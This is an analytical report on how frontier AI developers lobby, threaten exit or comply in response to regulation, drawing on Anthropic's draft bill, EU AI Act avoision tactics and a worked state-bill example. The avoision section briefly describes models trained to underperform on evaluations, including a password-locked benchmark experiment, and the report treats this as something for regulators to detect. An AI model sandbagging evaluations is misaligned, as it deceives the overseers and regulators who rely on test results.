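In June, Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he compared political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard. According to The Decoder, the framework would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not pick the most lenient one.

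On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). California's SB 53 uses similar figures to define which risks a developer must assess, not to limit when the government can act.

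Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Both would displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft had no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

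The June withdrawal is a plausible explanation. After losing its best products for almost three weeks, the company had good reason to want courts to review the Commerce Department's decisions. But that review could be less one-sided, and a wish for due process does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill's wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. He described the draft as a translation of the June framework for a few congressional offices, and said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company does not have to circulate its ideal bill, but thought it was a bad sign that Anthropic had offered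 this one as a template.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation that were much stricter than the draft.

| Subject | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | Mandatory testing by the government or licensed organisations, plus evaluators inside each company |
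| Blocking a model | Court order, for imminent risks only | Government power to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk |
| State frontier laws | Displaced | States free to go further in most areas |
| AI that helps build AI | Some provisions on the risks | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve future ones |

Amodei also wants companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. He opposes weakening existing liability law, so a company that complied with the new rules could still lose a lawsuit, according to the passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

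Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Lifland (2026) estimates that keeping to it throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. Both are medians of very uncertain forecasts from a group that favours a pause and considers Amodei's plan too weak.

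These estimates help to explain why a company would want such a rule in law. If a developer leads its nearest rival by L days and waiting delays it by d days, its lead falls to

L − d

if it waits alone, but remains L if both wait. An imaginary developer with a 90-day lead would lose about two-thirds of it by adopting the longer wait alone. With a law, its American rivals would wait too, and it would give up almost none of its lead over them. A sincere company would therefore want the law, but so would a cynical one that hoped to preserve its lead. Chinese developers might not wait at all, which is one reason Amodei combines the proposal with tighter export controls.

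### The antitrust suit

Competitors that want to slow down together also face a legal problem. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The suit's theory is that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly deprive customers of the benefits of competition, much as rivals who agree to raise prices do.

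Public statements alone seem to be weak evidence of such an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to plead facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just similar conduct. US law also generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation, even if the legislation would reduce competition. A private deal to postpone training runs would be much riskier.

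Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Antitrust law gives developers another reason to ask for regulation, because a statute can require a slowdown that they could not arrange among themselves without legal risk.

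### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences (headline of Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition.

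Others had voiced this suspicion before Sacks's quarrel with Anthropic. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley warned that industries usually end up capturing the agencies that oversee them, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent advocate of open-source AI, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so it also stood to gain if legislators agreed with LeCun.

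The economic argument is sound but limited. A rule that costs every covered company $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $50 billion, but 8.3 percent from one with $600 million. The larger company would gain overall if the rule kept out a rival that would have taken more than $50 million of its yearly profit. Open-weight developers could face an even greater disadvantage, as they would have under SB 1047.

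Kahn replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This answers the claim that rules would ruin AI, but not the claim that they would favour Anthropic. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses the second claim more directly, even though it opposes a central AI regulator. It finds that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors and have more often exploited existing rules. It also predicts that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would try to influence an AI regulator because AI threatens their income, which would make capture by developers only one of the dangers.

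Sacks's charge also fits some proposals better than others. A licence requirement can keep a company out of the market, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework mainly takes staff time. Amodei's plan would let the government block models, so it is closer to licensing than SB 53 was. Its effect on competition would depend heavily on details such as how quickly the government must decide and whether it tests a newcomer's model more severely than an incumbent's.

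### Research on how developers influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Unlike Sacks, the experts were mainly concerned that the industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others, rather than rules that shut out competitors.

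The interviewees identified several ways in which companies exert influence.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures are counts of what experts mentioned, not measures of how well each channel works, and 17 people cannot represent everyone in the field. The prominence of agenda-setting is still relevant because Altman's testimony and Amodei's essays are attempts to set an agenda. Even a company that believes everything it writes may avoid a debate about copyright or job losses by persuading legislators to debate waiting periods.

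*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. The technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the companies for it. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies also use AI safety to resist oversight.

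A regulator can reduce its dependence on developers by hiring its own technical staff and paying for independent research, as Wei and colleagues recommend. Rejecting all advice from developers would be a mistake, since nobody else has trained a frontier model. It is safer to ask several companies the same question and check their answers with someone who has no stake in the result.

### Telling sincere support from self-serving support

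A regulator who cannot observe a chief executive's motives for supporting a rule can still check whether the rule would bind the company, whether the company backs it once a legislature is considering a specific bill, and whether the rule exempts smaller firms.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Would the rule bind the company? | Yes, licences would have covered its best models | Yes, and it has adopted some of its proposals early |
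| Does it support live bills? | Opposed SB 1047, later endorsed Illinois's SB 315 | Endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, but drafted a bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act |
| Are smaller firms exempt? | Yes, below a capability threshold | Yes, the framework targets large developers |

As written, OpenAI's 2023 proposal passes the first test. It does badly on the second, because in 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a lighter measure than its own proposal. OpenAI could say that it had always wanted a federal agency, not a state one, but its 2025 testimony weakens that defence. Its record improved in 2026, when it endorsed a state law with yearly audits and let in outside evaluators.

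Anthropic does better on the first test. It accepted evaluators and a 14-day waiting period without knowing whether rivals would follow, and Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't. The 14-day wait is also a small sacrifice compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose.

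The draft bill damages Anthropic's previously good record on live legislation. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June the company told Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Four months later, its own draft would have displaced those laws in return for a weak federal power to block models. To Anthropic's credit, Amodei moved in the other direction in his essay after the criticism, but an essay commits a company to less than bill text does. The company has also funded a political network that supports stronger safeguards, which is costly but does not show which clauses it would accept.

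Support for exempting small firms is the weakest of the three tests, because Anthropic and OpenAI both pass it easily. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to spare younger companies that do not work at the frontier, but those companies are mostly customers of Anthropic and OpenAI, not rivals. The competitor with the most to lose is one that has just grown large enough for the rules to apply, so a regulator should look at how much they would cost that company in the first year.

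Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want an AI bill, though the White House may resist it. Each developer will then have to say which text it supports, and the amendments its lobbyists propose should be better evidence of its position than its chief executive's essays.

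## What the cases share, and how a regulator can predict the response

No frontier developer left a market or a state in any of the nine cases, and most of what the companies did instead cost them little.

| Case | Response threatened | Response made | Cost to the company | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act draft, 2023 (OpenAI) | Leaving the EU | Stayed and kept lobbying | A few days of bad publicity | General models escaped the high-risk category but got duties of their own |
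| EU rules after adoption, 2024–26 (Meta and others) | Withholding models | Meta withheld some models and refused the Code; most American rivals signed | Little revenue, more paperwork | Model duties unchanged, high-risk duties postponed |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (developers and investors) | An exodus of other companies | Lobbied for amendments and a veto | Lobbying costs | Wiener softened it, Newsom vetoed it, and a lighter law followed |
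| State frontier laws, 2025–26 (OpenAI, Google, Meta) | Federal preemption | Lobbied governors, the White House and Congress | Lobbying costs; OpenAI later accepted audits | Three states have laws, New York's in weaker form; no preemption statute |
| 2026 elections (Leading the Future) | Defeat for politicians who regulate AI | Spent about $8.1 million against Alex Bores | The money, and publicity for Bores | He lost to a co-sponsor of the same law |
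| California charity law, 2025 (OpenAI) | Leaving the state, by a press report that OpenAI denied | Stayed and settled | Promises on headquarters and safety | Law unchanged; the attorney general let the restructuring proceed |
| EU open-source exemption (Meta, Mistral) | None | Published some models, kept others closed | Control over the published copies | Exemption survives, except for systemic-risk models |
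| US chip export limits, 2022–25 (Nvidia) | None | Redesigned its chips to fit | Design work, and sales lost when the rule changed | Government tightened the limits |
| Federal rules for frontier AI, 2023–26 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | None | Asked for regulation | Access for outside evaluators; a 14-day wait at Anthropic | No statute, but improvised release controls |

### Patterns and exceptions

Talk of leaving came up in three cases, but no company left in any of them. Companies did withhold products, but mainly where this lost them little revenue, as when Meta withheld models it offered for free. Manus did move from China to Singapore, but to escape American investment limits rather than an AI safety law.

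Three empty threats are weak evidence that the fourth will be empty too. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a handful of cases, adds one to the number of times something happened and divides by the number of cases plus two. It puts the chance that the next threat is real at (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20 percent. That chance should be much lower for a large market, where more profit is at stake, and may be higher for a small one.

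Detailed requests changed more legal text than threats did. OpenAI's 2022 white paper and Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 both named provisions and proposed replacements, and legislators adopted something close to many of them. The veto of SB 1047 is a less clear example, because broad opposition may have influenced it more than any particular request did.

Companies also did best where a few decision-makers could change the outcome, such as two governors or the governments of France and Germany, and did worse with Congress and voters. Once a duty on frontier models became law, it usually survived. Colorado's AI law was replaced, but it regulated uses such as hiring and so affected far more businesses than a frontier law does. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No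 President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

Only Nvidia is known to have designed a product to fit under a threshold, but developers' secrecy about training compute could hide similar cases among AI models.

All nine cases became well known because a company objected, lobbied or spent money in public. Developers that quietly complied made no news, and neither did legislators who dropped a bill after a phone call, so the table is a better guide to which kinds of response to expect than to how often each occurs.

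### Who loses, and what they can do

To predict the response to a draft rule, a regulator should first list the companies the rule would cover and those just outside it, and estimate what each stands to lose. The same testing duty might cost one company two months of sales and force another to reveal a trade secret. Companies just outside the rule gain when it burdens their rivals, so they may support the draft. The companies hold most of the relevant figures, so the regulator should send them all the same written questions and check the answers against accounts, prices and past launch dates.

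The regulator can then estimate the cost, speed and reversibility of each company's possible responses. The entries below are rough starting points drawn from the cases.

| Response | Cost to the company | Speed | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Staff, tests, perhaps a delayed launch | Months | Mostly, though not the disclosures |
| Threaten to exit | Almost nothing | A day | Yes; OpenAI took two days |
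| Withdraw in part | Profit from the product withheld | At once | Yes |
| Relocate | Staff, leases, lost time | A year or more | With difficulty |
| Fit a definition | Redesign or weaker performance | A month for Nvidia; a training run for a model | Yes, with the next product |
| Lobby | Usually a few million dollars | Months | Yes |
| Change the deciding authority | Lobbying, and concessions in return | Often years | Hard once a statute passes |
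| Spend on elections | Millions or tens of millions | One election cycle | No |
| Sue | Legal fees and some goodwill | Months to years | Yes, until a court sets a precedent |
| Ask for rules | Staff time, and credibility if it retreats | Months | Yes |

A company will usually start with whatever is cheap, quick and easy to undo, and it can respond in several ways at once. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats such behaviour as rational adaptation rather than bad faith. It predicts that firms will reduce their formal exposure instead of their impact, move functions to other organisations or countries, shift risk onto customers and adopt practices that attract less attention. A rule can then appear to work while the harm occurs elsewhere. A good prediction therefore covers both what the company would do and where the risk would go.

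### Finding the cheaper way to comply

The next task is to read every definition, exemption and category in the draft and ask whether a company could satisfy its wording while doing less than the legislator intended. Yew and colleagues offer a taxonomy for this, which sorts avoision strategies into three tiers according to the part of the law they exploit. They count a strategy as avoision if it is lawful in letter, contrary to the AI Act's intent and worthwhile for the company.

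| Tier | What the company gains | Strategies | Precedent from another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The law no longer applies | Put a person or ordinary software between the AI and the user; distance the AI from the EU market | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals after the EU regulated genetic modification |
| Exemptions | Some or all duties disappear | Classify commercial work as research; publish a model that few others can use | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
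| Categories | Lighter duties apply | Present a specialised product as a general one; keep compute or test scores low; leave the heaviest duties to another company | Chrysler's car that counted as a light truck |

In the first tier, the company tries to take its product outside the Act's scope. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and able to operate with some autonomy, so a company could argue that software which only advises a human recruiter is not an AI system. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so job applicants might be no safer. Yew and colleagues also describe "reverse AI-washing", in which a company wraps its AI in conventional software and presents the whole as an ordinary program.

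A company using the second tier accepts that the law covers its field but claims an exemption. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, and does not clearly exclude commercial research from that exemption. A firm could run product development as research, collect patents and hire the best people, then give up the exemption once its competitors had fallen behind. Its staff could also use research data in products while managers deliberately ignored it. The dispute over whether the Act covers the 2026 breaches, which happened during testing, shows that the limits of this exemption matter to frontier developers.

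In the third tier, the company is still subject to the law but has fewer duties. It can get there in three ways. First, it can change the type of product, for example by selling a tutoring system as a general-purpose model, because education is a high-risk field. Second, it can lower the product's apparent risk by choosing benchmarks on which the model does badly, or by training the model to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which a password determined how well a model did on a benchmark. The third way they mention is to use small models, distillation, or training spread over so many devices that the compute is hard to measure.

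The last variant changes who is responsible. The provider of a high-risk system has more duties than the business that uses it. A provider can describe the intended uses narrowly, so that a customer who goes beyond them becomes the provider. The customer can adapt the system with written prompts instead of further training and argue that it has not substantially modified the system. Microsoft similarly argued under European data protection law that schools, not Microsoft, had to inform students about their data.

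The taxonomy is more useful for finding gaps than for forecasting, because most of its examples are hypothetical or come from other fields. No court had interpreted the Act when Yew and colleagues wrote, so some of the strategies might fail. Their comparison of deliberate underperformance with Volkswagen's devices for cheating emissions tests fits their own criteria poorly, because those devices were illegal and a developer that misled the Commission about a model's abilities could also face a fine.

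The criteria also depend on purpose and effect, which outsiders can rarely observe. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes may be unavoidable in written law and can lead to useful innovation. They deliberately leave out lobbying and standard-setting, although lobbying affected the rules in these nine cases far more than avoision did. After finding a gap, a regulator still has to estimate whether anyone would gain enough from the gap to use it.

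Some researchers now look for loopholes in their own proposals. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log how they use their computing power, so that outsiders can check how much goes into making AI more capable. Its supplement on attacks and loopholes concludes that the basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, while a second supplement estimates that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. A legislature could publish the same kind of analysis with a bill, ideally written by people who did not help draft the bill.

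### Who else could decide, and how to keep score

A regulator also needs to know who could overrule it, how soon they could act and how easily the companies can reach them. For a regulator in an American state, they include the governor, the courts, next year's legislature and Congress. Federal agencies may try as well. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal rules. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports.

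Congress does have that power, and small differences in wording could decide which state laws survive. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties for developers on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In November its co-sponsor Lori Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. A new state law requiring strict testing might be barred under the FRONTIER Act but allowed under floor preemption.

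The last step is to write the predictions down. Each should name an event that anyone can check, a deadline and a probability. Once the deadline has passed, the regulator can calculate the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability it gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, so an agency that averages more than that over many predictions would have done better by admitting ignorance. Deadlines matter because almost any prediction about lobbying comes true eventually.

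### A worked example

Suppose a large American state considers a bill in 2027 that would take effect on 1 January 2028. Under the first draft, an outside evaluator must test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before anyone may offer it in the state. A test takes 60 days and costs the developer $5 million. The fine for skipping it is $10 million per model.

The three developers below and their finances are imaginary. Each of the first two earns a fifth of its profit in the state and replaces its best model every 180 days. "Added profit" is what a new model earns beyond the one it replaces.

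| | Market leader | Efficient developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | 5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Added profit worldwide, per day | $10 million | $2 million | None; it lives on advertising |
| Cost of testing and waiting, per model | $125 million | $29 million | $5 million and a late release |

Complying would cost the market leader $120 million in added profit (60 days in the state at $2 million a day), plus the fee. It would probably launch elsewhere on time and in the state two months late, as several companies have done in the EU. Staying under the threshold would mean cutting its compute to less than a fifth. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, that amounts to giving up almost 11 months of progress (ln 5 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.90 years). The fine is clearly too low, because paying it would be far cheaper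 than waiting, although a well-known company is unlikely to defy the law openly.

The company would also lobby. With two new models a year, the law costs it $250 million annually. If a campaign costs $5 million and gains nothing when it fails, it is worth running whenever its chance of success exceeds 5 ÷ 250, or 2 percent.

A better option for the efficient developer is to stop training at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth less than planned, and avoid the law entirely. At the same rate of improvement, it loses only about seven weeks of progress (ln 1.26 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.13 years). The full-sized model would add $360 million in profit over its 180 days, so stopping early pays unless it reduces that profit by more than $29 million, or 8 percent. The developer might even endorse the bill, which would burden its larger rival without applying to its own model.

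Such a developer is plausible. In the forum thread started by backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would then need about 10^26, almost exactly the threshold in the bill.

The open-weight developer could publish on schedule, without losing sales, under a licence that excludes people and companies in the state, much as Meta excluded EU developers. Residents could still find copies on other websites, but law-abiding local companies could not use the model. The first draft would delay the leader's products and leave two equally capable models untested.

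A second draft could respond to each of these predictions.

- It covers any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations or spends more than $500 million a year on AI research, and tests each new flagship model however much compute it took. The efficient developer spends more than that.
- Evaluators start work during the last weeks of training and must finish within 10 days of its end. If they miss the deadline, the developer may release the model.
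- Publishing weights counts as offering the model in the state if the publisher does business there, whatever the licence says.
- The fine is twice the added profit earned in the state from an untested model, with a minimum of $50 million.
- The state assigns the evaluator and receives its findings in full.

The final change addresses an existing problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions. Anthropic had a legitimate concern about helping other developers, but a confidential report to the state would address it while giving the regulator more information than the public receives.

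Whoever writes the second draft also has to decide how precisely to describe a test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named testing protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding detail as knowledge improves. Under that approach, the bill would require tests adequate to reveal abilities that could cause mass casualties, and let the state publish and revise the methods.

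| Developer | Predicted response to the first draft | Predicted response to the second draft | Cost per model under the second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | Launches 60 days late in the state and lobbies hard | Launches up to 10 days late and takes its case to Congress | $25 million |
| Efficient developer | Stays below the threshold and may endorse the bill | Has its models tested and disputes what counts as research spending | $9 million |
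| Open-weight developer | Excludes the state in its licence | Tests before publishing or keeps the model closed, and may sue | $5 million and up to 10 days' delay |

Redrafting the bill makes lobbying less attractive but does not stop it. The leader now saves $50 million a year if it defeats the bill, so a $5 million campaign needs a 10 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 2 percent. The efficient developer needs a 28 percent chance and might leave the lobbying to a trade association. Redrafting does not reduce the risk of federal preemption, since the FRONTIER Act's bar on new state auditing duties could displace either version.

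The regulator can now record its predictions. The probabilities here are judgements based on the nine cases, and each assumes that the state adopts the draft in question without major changes.

| Event | Deadline | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer or its trade association publicly asks the governor for a veto or amendments | 31 October 2027 | 95% | 95% |
| A frontier developer moves its headquarters out of the state and blames the law | 31 December 2028 | 2% | 2% |
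| A covered model launches in the state at least 30 days later than elsewhere | 31 December 2028 | 75% | 10% |
| A leading developer releases a flagship model and declares between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations | 31 December 2028 | 40% | 10% |
| An open-weight licence excludes the state | 31 December 2028 | 40% | 10% |
| Congress displaces the testing duty | 31 December 2028 | 20% | 20% |

If a model launches late under the first draft, the 75 percent forecast scores (0.75 − 1)², or about 0.06. If no model does, the forecast scores 0.56, and the regulator should ask whether it overestimated the delay or the companies' willingness to inconvenience customers in the state.

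### What counter-measures cost

Market-access rules remove most of the benefit of relocation and are probably the strongest countermeasure available to a large market. Their legal risk grows the further they reach. An American state can regulate what companies sell to its residents with much less legal risk than it can regulate training in another state, and the second draft's rule on published weights would invite a constitutional challenge. A small jurisdiction also risks losing access to products. The rules burden foreign start-ups more than large developers, since start-ups must learn the law of every place where someone might use their model.

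An anti-circumvention clause lets a regulator disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid a duty. Tax codes in many countries have one. It deters schemes that nobody foresaw, but it makes the law less certain for honest companies. A developer that trained efficient models for ordinary commercial reasons might have to prove that it was not trying to stay below the threshold. Narrower clauses cause less uncertainty, but they stop only the schemes their drafters thought of. Yew and colleagues suggest clarifying that a system remains covered if the company has added a human or software layer, using technical standards to settle what an open-source release must include, and requiring independent risk assessments where companies now classify themselves.

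Delegated power to update a rule would have helped when Nvidia's redesigned chips reached the market. But if a regulator can change the rule, a company planning a training run cannot be sure which threshold will apply when the run ends. Notice periods reduce this uncertainty but slow the regulator's response. The power also carries a legal risk in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Congress would need to grant the power explicitly.

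The regulator must also be able to use the power well. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's safety practices better than they can prescribe them, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty. They accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if those assumptions are wrong. The last assumption may well be wrong for a newly covered company with 200 employees.

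Coordination between jurisdictions deals with both relocation and the complaint about conflicting rules, but it is slow. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) notes that governments needed three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took another eight to enter into force. A compute threshold could be out of date long before such an agreement took effect. Agreements that many countries join also tend to demand less of them. The 2015 Paris Agreement avoided most binding obligations partly so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate.

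A central body would make lobbying cheaper because companies could do it all in one place. If institutions are scattered, though, only large companies can afford to send people to all of them. Cihon and colleagues suggest that small groups of like-minded governments may move faster. For AI testing, such a group could start by using the same definitions and accepting one another's test results, which would spare developers duplicate tests. But a developer could then choose to have its models tested by the least careful member, and the whole group would be relying on that member's results.

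Lobbying disclosure is the cheapest and least powerful of these measures. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, based on federal filings, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. A regulator can infer from the increase that the companies expect decisions worth influencing, but not what they asked for, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

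Regulators would learn more from the amendments companies propose than from their spending, as was the case with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047. A legislature could require companies to file any wording they send to lawmakers or officials, with genuine secrets removed, and could publish it before the vote. Filing would take little work, since the text already exists. But some lobbyists would switch to telephone calls, and companies might become less candid about weaknesses in their own security.

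### When an objection reveals a bad rule

Companies sometimes oppose a rule because it is badly designed, and a regulator that treats every complaint as a bluff will miss this. OpenAI was right to complain about the EU's early misuse exemption, as were manufacturers about missing technical standards and start-ups about the first version of SB 1047.

In each case the objectors cited a specific provision and described a problem that an outsider could check. Such objections deserve attention even when the company would profit from the remedy. Predictions of an exodus or of prison for honest mistakes were much harder to tie to anything in the bill. When the regulator cannot tell which kind of objection it has received, it can ask the company to write a replacement clause that achieves the same aim. A company with a real technical problem should be able to do this, and the regulator can then check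 the new clause for gaps as carefully as it would check its own draft.

An objection is also more credible when companies with opposed interests share it. If a seller of hosted models and an open-weight developer both find a test unworkable, the test is probably at fault, particularly if an independent engineer agrees. If only the companies that would pay for a rule object, and each gives a different reason, the rule may just be expensive, and legislators may still decide the cost is justified.

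Support can be informative in the same way. In the worked example, the efficient developer would welcome the first draft because it could avoid the test by training a slightly smaller model. A regulator that receives an unexpected endorsement should check whether the rule would require the company to do anything. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53. Anthropic's later request for a lower threshold is more credible than an endorsement of a rule that doesn't affect the company's products, because the change would bind Anthropic itself.
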